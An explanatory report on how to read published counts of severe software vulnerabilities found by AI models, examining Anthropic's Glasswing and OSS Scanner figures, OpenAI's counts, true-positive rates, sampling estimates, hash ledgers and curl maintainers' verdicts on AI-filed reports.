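# How to Interpret Counts of Severe Security Flaws Found by AI

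## Security flaws, how they are recorded, and the claims at issue

A security flaw is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the software's owner never meant to allow. Finding these flaws used to take rare skill and a lot of patience. Around the start of 2026, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude, became good at it, and the companies that build them began to publish counts of what they had found. They reported hundreds of flaws in February, thousands in April, and tens of thousands of suspected flaws by the autumn. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published the most detail, much of it through Project Glasswing, a programme it began in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its strongest models. Anthropic also sells those models, which is one reason to look closely at how it counts flaws.

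A large count may mean that the world's software is in more danger than anyone thought, or that existing flaws have become easier to find. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the publisher counted, how serious the flaws are, and whether anyone has the time and means to deal with them. Answering these questions requires some terms that press reports tend to use loosely.

### From bug to patch

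A program that prints visitor badges for an office might set aside a small stretch of memory, called a buffer, with room for 16 letters, and copy in whatever name it receives. If the programmer forgot to check the name's length, the mistake could go unnoticed for years because every visitor's name has fit.

The missing check is a bug, which means any defect, whether or not it affects security. When a name is too long for the buffer, the extra letters overwrite whatever the program stores next to it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Whether the bug is also a vulnerability, or security flaw, depends on things outside that line of code, such as who can enter names. If a receptionist types every name, on a machine where she can already do anything she likes, an overlong name crashes her program and she restarts it, but nobody has gained anything. If visitors type their own names into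 a web page, a stranger can crash the program whenever he likes, and perhaps do worse.

The standard definition makes the same distinction. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the main public catalogue of flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). They define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", which means that secrets leak, data changes or a service stops. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

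In the front-desk example, a tester types forty letter As and the program crashes. That input is a proof of concept, because it demonstrates the flaw by triggering it. An exploit takes more work. The attacker has to learn what lies beyond the buffer and choose the extra letters so that the program does something he wants, such as running his command, instead of crashing. Modern systems make this harder, and many overflows never lead to more than a crash. The patch is a single line that refuses any name over 16 letters, but an office that keeps running the old version is still vulnerable.

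Real cases can be almost this simple. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. Its file-sharing code copied data from the network into a 128-byte buffer, starting 32 bytes in, which left 96 bytes of room. The only length check allowed up to 400 bytes, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the buffer's end. The usual defences did not apply to this code, and Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic used for Project Glasswing, wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the server.

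Carlini and colleagues describe a different case in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. In 2003 a programmer introduced a harmless mismatch between two numbers. In 2010 someone reorganised the surrounding code, which turned the mismatch into a vulnerability. A specially built video could now make the program write a few bytes in the wrong place and crash. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit and did not rate it critical. They write that a vulnerability on its own is "only a potential weakness", but a bare count of vulnerabilities adds one for the FFmpeg flaw and one for the FreeBSD flaw.

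### Who handles a flaw

The finder of a flaw may be an employee, an independent researcher, a criminal or a piece of software. Fuzzers, programs that feed huge amounts of random input to other programs and watch for crashes, were finding flaws long before language models. A well-meaning finder reports the flaw privately and publishes only after a patch or a deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The customary deadline is 90 days. For reports sent from January 2027 on, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest.

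The report goes to a maintainer, the person responsible for the software. At a large company that may be a paid security team; in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, it is often a volunteer. Someone then has to triage the report, which means reproducing the problem, deciding whether it is a vulnerability and judging how urgent it is. The usual ratings are low, medium, high and critical, often assigned with the help of a scoring formula called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Someone then has to write, test and release a patch.

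If the flaw is going to become public, it should get a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-4747 for the FreeBSD flaw. These identifiers are issued by numbering authorities, many of which are the software's own makers, though research groups, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties can also be authorities. The authority closest to the product has the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body has to decide whether the flaw is real and, if so, direct another authority to number it. MITRE, an American non-profit that acts as an authority of last resort, will take a request directly from the finder when the maker refuses to request a number or cannot be reached, provided the claim is new and valid.

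The resulting CVE record names at least one product and the type or cause of the flaw. It can be published before the flaw is fixed. Under the CVE Program's rules, authorities should not assign CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A company can therefore find and fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in its own internal systems without any of them appearing in the catalogue.

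Open-source maintainers can also publish a security advisory on GitHub, the website that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Each advisory has its own identifier, beginning with GHSA, so one flaw can have several identifiers. On the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings in open-source software, a memory overflow in the network analysis tool Wireshark is listed as ANT-2026-Y5M37QY4, which is Anthropic's own number, as GHSA-3q2h-7599-7r76 and as CVE-2026-15165. The dashboard's total of 733 identifiers (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories) may therefore represent considerably fewer separate flaws. The total also omits some flaws, because some maintainers release a fix without publishing an advisory.

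A CVE record can contain little detail. For years the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, added severity scores and lists of affected products to the records, a process it calls enrichment. NIST (2026) reports that it enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has listed every record but routinely enriched only priority ones. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has already supplied one. The only severity score for a flaw found today may therefore come from the software's maker.

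NIST gives first priority to flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and aims to process them within one business day, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site covering government technology. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, keeps the catalogue. It covers vulnerabilities that attackers have actually used, a much narrower test than whether someone could use them. The security company VulnCheck maintains a similar list.

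The last people in the process are those who install patches, including system administrators, hospital IT departments and ordinary users. Their delay matters because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was, and target machines that still run the old version. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about, and an N-day is one that is public but not yet patched everywhere. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous. When Anthropic marks a flaw as patched "upstream", it means that the maintainer has released a fix, but not necessarily that many users have installed it.

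### The claims, in order

The first large count came with the release of the model Claude Opus 4.6, which Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) dates to 5 February. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic, wrote that they had "found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities" in open-source software. They concentrated on memory errors like the one in the badge program, since a crash makes these fairly easy to confirm, and people then checked the findings.

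The wording soon changed. When Anthropic launched a code-scanning product later that month, it referred to "over 500 vulnerabilities in production open-source codebases", without mentioning severity. By 6 March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) was referring to "more than 500 zero-day vulnerabilities". These may well be the same 500 flaws, and all three descriptions may be true of them. But "high-severity" describes how much damage a flaw could do and "zero-day" describes who knows about it, so a trivial flaw can be a zero-day.

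On 7 April the reported count rose from hundreds to thousands. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced the model Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to it for defensive work, and gave more than 40 other organisations access too. Anthropic wrote that the model had "already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", some of them in every major operating system and web browser. The same page also refers to "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical. The technical post that Carlini and colleagues published that day was more careful. They could not be certain that the flaws were as severe as the model had rated them, and their estimate of the total relied on 198 reports that human experts had reviewed. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so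 they withheld the details.

Anthropic published the next figure on 22 May, in an update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company stated that it and about 50 partners had found "more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities" in systemically important software, but a few paragraphs later it credited the ten thousand to the partners alone. It separately reported 23,019 suspected flaws from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical.

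People easily confused the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* attributed the ten thousand to the 1,000 open-source projects, dropped "high" from the headline and reported that only 97 had been patched. The 97 cannot cover every flaw the model had found, because Anthropic's update credits Mozilla with fixing 271 in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

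The word "disclosed" can also mislead. The day after the update, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, forwarded the new dashboard's text, in which Anthropic reported having "disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities", to an open-source security mailing list. Anthropic meant that it had told the maintainers privately, though a casual reader would take "disclosed" to mean published.

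Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by 8 October the scan's total had grown to "over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities", about 6,000 of which people had reviewed. On 2 November the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before any triage. By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers and knew that maintainers had patched 629 of them.

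The February count of 500 covers flaws that people had checked and that Anthropic had rated high in severity. The count of 37,966 nine months later includes suspected flaws of every severity, most of them unchecked, so the apparent increase of roughly 76-fold means very little. The May count of ten thousand covers yet another set of software and comes from dozens of organisations that did their own counting.

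Outsiders have had trouble testing these claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic has partly responded with a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and it changes if even one letter of the text changes. Anthropic publishes the hash of a finding first and the finding itself once the disclosure window closes, so that anyone can check that the two match. A match is good evidence that nobody rewrote the finding in between, but not that the flaw is real or severe.

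VulnCheck has checked that ledger more persistently than any other outsider. It sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest of its own. In an early review, Garrity, who writes for the company, counted only 27 fixed findings in the ledger, although Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 findings and referred to 88 published advisories. The FreeBSD flaw, one of the best-known results of the effort, was missing, but by 2 November it appeared in the dashboard's list of CVE records.

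## How a raw finding becomes a confirmed flaw

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidates from its open-source scan. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 6,009 valid, which Anthropic reports as a true positive rate of 94.2%. This rate measures something narrower than the chance that any one of the 37,966 candidates is a serious new flaw, because of how a finding gets from the model's initial output to a firm's verdict.

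### The checks, step by step

Carlini and colleagues described the process in April. They put a program and its source code into a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection. They ask Claude to rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that checks passwords or reads raw data from the internet may get a 5. They then run many copies of Claude on the highest-ranked files, one file per copy, so that the copies don't all find the same bug. Each copy's instruction amounts to one sentence asking for a security vulnerability.

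Each copy reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be and runs the program to test the guess. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it. In tests by Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, the model likewise wrote a proof of concept, ran it in a scratch environment and read the result, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

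A tool called AddressSanitizer is very good at confirming memory errors. Programmers build it into a test version of the program, where it checks every use of memory and halts the program as soon as one falls outside the permitted range. In the badge program, the seventeenth letter would trigger it. If a reported flaw isn't real, the model's input triggers no error. Carlini and colleagues write that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that the earlier model Opus 4.6 had found this way, and all 112 turned out to be real.

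An error message doesn't show how much harm a bug can do, though. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source code and grades the worst crash from each on a five-step severity scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the bottom two steps, a handful on the next two, and ten on the top step, where an attacker controls what the program does next.

Some flaws never cause a crash. One finding on the dashboard is in Rocket.Chat, a messaging server, where an outsider could skip the login and gain an administrator's powers while the program ran normally. A test can show that someone got in, but a person still has to know who was supposed to have access. That is obvious for a login page but much less so for permissions deep inside a large system. Roughly seven in ten of the 95 CVE records listed on the November dashboard describe memory errors, so the high true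 positive rate may be partly due to how easy those errors are to check.

After the scan, another copy of Mythos Preview checks whether the reported bug is "real and interesting". This step removes real bugs that would affect only one user in a million. It is less reliable for confirming that a bug exists, because the second copy may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

People at six outside firms hired by Anthropic then reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real and rate its severity. Someone also checks whether a fix already exists before writing to the maintainer. The proof of concept saves a lot of work here. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains a widely used encryption library, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer".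 He had found the AI reports of 18 months earlier appalling.

Anthropic sends most reports to maintainers directly, without going through the outside firms. By 2 November, it had sent 3,225 of 5,087 reported findings this way, and the dashboard warns that these may include false positives. In the May version of the dashboard, Anthropic explained that it did this when maintainers asked for unchecked findings. The November version says that this "also happens" on request, which suggests that there are now other reasons. Anthropic's written policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still says that every report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. That is hard to reconcile with sending nearly two-thirds of reports directly, unless Anthropic's own staff checked them first, and in May the company called such reports "unvetted".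 A finding that the dashboard counts as reported may therefore be unconfirmed.

### What "valid" includes

Anthropic defines the true positive rate as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and findings that the maintainer won't fix. A duplicate may be a bug that somebody reported months ago. A "won't fix" bug is real, but the maintainer is unlikely to repair it, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach it or the project was never meant to defend against that kind of attack.

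Anthropic counts both because the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report, and only the maintainer can decide whether to fix the flaw. Anthropic also acknowledges that the firms are sometimes wrong, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

A small test shows how much a scanner's accuracy rate depends on whether duplicates count as correct. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports to maintainers who sign up, with no human review beforehand. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, assessed 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. Help Net Security reports that one was invalid, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The scanner was right 99% of the time (96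 of 97) by the dashboard's definition, which includes duplicates, but 88% of its findings were real, new and worth sending, which is what matters to a busy maintainer.

By late August, Anthropic put the true-positive rate at 91.4%. VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) doubted this figure in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). That evidence is weak because duplicates count as true positives, and Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it merely edits the details and issues a new hash. Garrity is more convincing when he lists what a maintainer would ask, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. Maintainers can be much stricter than the firms. At curl, a common tool for transferring data, they confirmed only one of five findings from Mythos as a vulnerability.

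The rise in the confirmation rate between August and November can't come from new reviews alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) compares the November figures with those of 26 August, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576. The number reviewed then rose by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. The firms must review a finding before confirming it, so some of the new confirmations must be of findings they had already reviewed by 26 August.

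Perhaps some of the 432 unconfirmed findings in August were still waiting for a decision, or the firms reversed some rejections, or Anthropic removed withdrawn findings from the total. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic explains why three other totals fell, but not this change. The rise from 91.4% to 94.2% is therefore poor evidence that the model has become more accurate.

### The estimate of 3,900

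The 94.2% covers findings of every severity. Anthropic published the most detailed figures for severe flaws on 22 May. By then, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all at the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 valid (90.6%) and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical (62.4%). Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them, and 165 were not valid.

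Anthropic then assumed that the rest of the 6,202 would turn out the same way:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,873

It concluded that the scan was on track for "nearly 3,900" high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source code, even if the model found nothing more.

The 62.4% comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. If the 1,752 findings were a random sample, the standard error would be the square root of 0.624 × 0.376 ÷ 1,752, or about 1.2 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 60.2% to 64.7%. Applied to all 6,202 findings, that gives between 3,730 and 4,010 severe flaws. The range should be a little narrower, because only the other 4,450 findings are still in doubt.

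The formula only works for a random sample, and the reviewed findings were certainly not a random sample of all candidates. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they send the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers. The May figures support this. The firms had reviewed 1,900 findings, and the model had rated roughly nine in ten of those high or critical. Only 27% of all candidates had such a rating, so a random 1,900 would have included about 510 of them.

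The software supply-chain company Echo noticed the same problem. It cautions in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* that May's overall rate of 90.8% may reflect little besides "how good the best candidates were". Anthropic had not published an accuracy figure for the other 21,000.

The estimate of 3,900 covers only severe-rated findings, so assessing those first does not in itself bias it. The estimate does depend on which 1,752 of the 6,202 the firms assessed first, and Anthropic has not published how it chose them. It may have sent the critical findings before the high ones. It may also have started with those that had the clearest proof of concept, since a clear crash takes less time to check than a subtle claim about permissions. In that case, the remaining 4,450 would probably be confirmed at a lower rate. The rate could also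 be higher, for example if the firms began with the most heavily tested projects, where real flaws are hardest to find.

The margin of error covers neither possibility, and either could easily change the total by more than that margin. Each ten-percentage-point change in the confirmation rate among the 4,450 changes the total by 445, about three times the sampling margin. If reviewers confirmed them at half the earlier rate, the total would be about 2,480.

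Anthropic's figures have already changed this much once. Its April claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 reviewed reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised this at the time. Reviewers gave exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of those reports. For a random sample of 198, the margin of error would be about four points. Six weeks later, with nearly nine times as many reviews, people had confirmed only 62% of the severe-rated findings as severe.

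The two percentages measure slightly different things, because the first counts agreement at every level of severity and may leave out reports that proved invalid. Still, a gap of 27 points is far too large to be chance. Either the first 198 reports were unusually good or the change in definition explains most of the gap, and a margin of error does not account for either possibility.

Another weakness of the estimate is that it can count the same flaw more than once. If duplication were as common as in the OSS Scanner test, about 440 of the 3,900 findings would be duplicates.

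If Anthropic picked 400 of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates at random, had the firms check them and published the result, readers would know the share of valid findings in the backlog to within about five percentage points. The firms have already reviewed 16 times that number. However, most of the 400 would be minor bugs, and the reviewers could have spent the time on dangerous ones. Someone whose main aim is to protect users should check the worst findings first, but those results can't be used to estimate the share of valid findings among the less severe ones.

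In February, people could still check each of the 500 or so flaws, Axios reported. The number of unreviewed findings grew from about 21,100 in May to 31,590 in November, partly because the May total covered only Mythos Preview, while the November total includes other Claude models.

### The partners' ten thousand

Outsiders cannot do this arithmetic for the partners' ten thousand severe flaws, the other large figure of 22 May, because Anthropic did not publish how many candidates the partners started with, how many they checked, who rated the severity or how they handled duplicates. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 new participants on 2 June, repeated the figure without a breakdown.

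The May update gives totals for only two partners. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but the update does not give the rate. Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox are easier to trust because Mozilla fixed them all, and maintainers rarely change code to fix a flaw that doesn't exist.

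The count of ten thousand is at least plausible. It averages about 200 for each of the roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic wrote that most had found hundreds. The partners also know their own code and how they use it, so their severity ratings could be better than those of a model or an outside firm. But if they mostly passed on the model's ratings, and those were right only as often as in the open-source scan, the count would fall to about 6,200. The published figures don't show whether the partners made their own ratings or passed on the model's.

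### What the hashes prove

For its own findings, Anthropic gives outsiders one thing they can check themselves, the ledger of hashes. It prepares a file in a fixed format for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The file lists the project, the type of bug, and the exact version and location in the code. It also includes a description, steps to reproduce the problem, the severity ratings so far, and a separate hash of the proof of concept.

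Anthropic then uses a public formula called SHA-3-512 to turn the file into a string of 128 characters, and publishes the string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, so attackers learn nothing from it. There is also no known way to make a second file with the same string, so Anthropic cannot secretly replace the file with a better one.

Besides showing that Anthropic had a finding, the file preserves the model's original severity rating. If an outside firm later revises its own rating, readers can see both the old and the new one, and Anthropic can't claim that the model was right from the start.

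A matching hash does not prove that the text is true, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashed files "could be empty". Someone could describe an imaginary flaw in the badge program, publish the hash, release the description 90 days later and get a match.

The ledger's dates also need careful reading. A hash proves that a file existed by the time someone outside Anthropic saw the hash. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Garrity found that the dates on which findings supposedly became public were also misleading, because Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk. Firm evidence of a date requires a copy that an outsider saved. Anthropic helps by publishing a checksum, a hash of the whole record, with each dated version of the dashboard.

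The public can learn little from a hash until Anthropic releases the text behind it. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings in June that were still secret after the 90-day deadline. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only a crossed-out hash and a date. By 2 November it had withdrawn 419 of the 7,349 entries and marked another 1,654 as duplicates. Many of the withdrawals may be innocent corrections, but outsiders can't tell a false alarm from a real flaw that somebody else had reported first. The ledger also leaves out at least 30,000 of the candidates, because Anthropic lists only findings that it has reported or plans to report.

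### What other developers count

Other developers publish less about their checks, and their counts rarely use the same units as Anthropic's. OpenAI sells a code-scanning tool, Codex Security. In March, OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days of scanning outside customers' code. By June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) instead counted fixed findings of every severity. The security firm Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a project that helps open-source maintainers find and fix flaws, and publishes a running total on its *Issues found* page.

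| Finder | Number | Unit counted | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source scan, November, Anthropic | 6,009 | Findings judged valid, any severity | Outside firms hired by Anthropic |
| Glasswing partners, May, Anthropic | Over 10,000 | High or critical vulnerabilities | Not published |
| Mozilla, in the same update, Anthropic | 271 | Vulnerabilities found and fixed in one Firefox version | Mozilla |
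| Codex Security, March, OpenAI | 11,353 | High or critical findings | The tool itself, where it could run a test |
| Codex Security, June, OpenAI | Over 500,000 | Findings that appear to be fixed | An automatic check |
| Codex Security, June, OpenAI | Over 70,000 | Findings marked as fixed | Human reviewers |
| Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits | 2,036 | Potential bugs reported | Security researchers, then maintainers |

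OpenAI's half a million findings can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 6,009. OpenAI's count covers more than 30,000 codebases, many of them presumably private, and a finding in it need not be a vulnerability that an outside expert would recognise. OpenAI also reported in March that false positives had fallen by more than half during testing, but it didn't give the rate before or after. The same announcement reported 14 CVE identifiers for flaws the tool had found in open-source projects, a number that is easier to check. Other finders had also reported two of those flaws.

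Trail of Bits divides its 2,036 reports into 1,357 "reported + confirmed", 213 with a proposed fix and 466 with a fix already in the software. The firm also notes that the total includes reports closed during triage. Because the three groups add up to exactly 2,036, the closed reports must be counted in them, most likely in the first, so readers can't safely treat all 1,357 as confirmed bugs. The 466 are the safest part of the count, because in each case a project has accepted a change to its code.

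## When a real bug is not a security flaw

Maintainers who accept a fix agree that the code had a bug, but they may still deny that the bug was a security flaw. A report can describe a bug correctly and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability, because that also depends on who could trigger the bug and what they would gain.

The badge program illustrates the usual reasons. The receptionist who crashes it gains nothing she didn't already have. Suppose the program also contains an old copying routine with the same missing check. That bug is real too, but no input can reach it because the rest of the program no longer uses the routine. Or suppose the program shows each visitor's name on a screen in the lobby. A tester might report this as a leak of private data, but if the manual describes the screen, the program is doing what its owner wanted. The manual might also include an instruction to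 shorten names before sending them to the program from a web page. If a web developer skips that step, the security flaw is in his site, and he needs to fix his own code.

### Whom the software defends against

A project needs a threat model to settle such cases, which states whom the software defends against and what an attacker might control. The essay *not a security issue* (2026) describes several threat models. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, treats data from the network as hostile but trusts the operating system and the developer's own code. The web framework Django publishes examples of reports it considers invalid. In most of them, the reporter passes unchecked input to an internal function and then blames the function. Google's Chrome team excludes attacks by someone who is already at the computer and can run programs as its user, because a browser can't defend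 itself against the operating system.

A mismatch between the manual and the code can be an ordinary bug or a vulnerability. A function that stops with an error instead of returning the empty result described in the manual has an ordinary bug. But if a function is documented as making text safe to put on a web page, and it doesn't, that is a vulnerability, because other programmers relied on it for security.

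The file-transfer tool curl has one of the most detailed lists of exclusions. People use curl as a command to move data to and from internet addresses, and many other programs, including some on phones, cars and televisions, use its library, libcurl. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists 19 kinds of problem that the project generally doesn't treat as vulnerabilities, with reasons. A flaw that only lets a malicious server crash curl usually doesn't count, because such a server could already stall the transfer or send enormous amounts of data. A flaw that requires tricking someone into typing a peculiar curl command usually doesn't count either, because the attacker could just as well trick that person into typing one that deletes their files.

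AI scanners can apply such a list themselves. *not a security issue* describes scans of curl in May, in which one scanner found that curl processes the parts of a web form with a function that calls itself for each part, without limit. The scanner built a 150,000-line configuration file, and AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches memory errors, confirmed the crash. The scanner still filed the finding as an ordinary bug, because only someone who already controls curl's settings could trigger it.

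The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, tried this on a larger scale. Before scanning 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5 in August, it invited the teams in charge to write threat models, and 75 teams did, covering more than 180 repositories. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that a scan with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than a scan without one, because the model did less work rediscovering deliberate design decisions. Scans with a reviewed threat model also produced fewer findings that the threat model ruled out, though the foundation gives no count. The foundation's reports rank problems by how pressing they are given how people use the software, so a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches ranks lower.

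One project may ignore an attacker who is another project's main concern. curl sets a higher bar for treating a bug as a security flaw when only someone already on the local machine or network can exploit it. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has to stop an ordinary user from taking over the machine. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to look for flaws in the kernel. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the model found 2,300 candidates, reproduced 1,700 and produced 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary account full control. It is hard to dispute that those 948 results matter for security, since each exploit does what the kernel is supposed to prevent.

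Maintainers who write a threat model also have to handle the reports that fall within it, so they have a motive to define it narrowly. Their decisions do get some outside review. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug in how it compares a website's name with its certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. The bug affected only names that start with a dot, such as ".example.com". The internet's naming system doesn't allow these, so an attacker would usually need enough access to the victim's machine to add the name by hand. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, calls this sort of risk "lower than LOW", and his team refused to issue a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked the team for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 and then agreed with the team.

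### Two scans of curl

One appeal doesn't prove that curl always separates security flaws from other bugs correctly. But curl publishes every vulnerability report after dealing with it, including the ones it rejects, so its reports are useful for comparing an AI's verdicts with those of maintainers.

On 6 May 2026, curl received the results of a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of its code. Someone with access to the model had run the scan for the project. The results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The scan also found about twenty bugs that the model did not class as vulnerabilities,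 and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them.

Six months later, curl signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner. On 5 November the service emailed the maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 findings it had classed as ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts on the 45.

| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
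| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 0 | 1 |
| Total claimed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

The finding that had matters backwards recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the very flaw it warned about.

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, which is close to the 94.2% true positive rate that Anthropic reports for its main open-source scan. Yet only 11% of the same reports described vulnerabilities by curl's standards. A scanner can therefore find real bugs nearly every time and still misclassify most of them as security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

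An interim tally reached the press first. On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that they had by then accepted six as low severity, which leaves nine apparently undecided. In the final count they rejected 40 of 45, or 89%, up from 56%, so they must have changed their minds about at least one of the six they had accepted. The maintainers agreed that 36 of the 40 rejected reports described real bugs, though a reader who sees "rejected" is likely to think of false alarms. Eleven of the reported bugs were still waiting for a fix on 18 November.

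### Why the line is hard to draw

Many of these bugs depend on rare circumstances. libcurl has a huge number of options, and Stenberg complains that AI models try strange combinations of them until something unexpected happens. Often no real program would use that combination, or the fault would appear every time and any developer would notice it in testing. Most of the scanner's findings were problems that no user had ever run into, unlike the bugs that users generally report.

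In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) described AI as great at finding bugs and "still weak at understanding security context". He doesn't think people are much better at it. In a blog post that month, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) defended the reports against readers who wanted him to throw them all away. He wrote that invented flaws, a serious problem for curl earlier, had practically disappeared since the spring. The models still misjudged where a bug becomes a vulnerability, he wrote, but so did human reporters.

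Curl's own figures support him up to a point. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports it received turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. But this isn't a comparison of people with machines, because by October Stenberg had seen hundreds of reports within a few months, and AI had played some part in every one. The selection of reports may matter more. A person usually decided which of the AI's findings to send to curl, while OSS Scanner sent everything it had classed as a vulnerability, as well as the 23 ordinary bugs. A reporter who reads the documentation first and drops weak claims would lower the share of ordinary bugs even if the model didn't improve.

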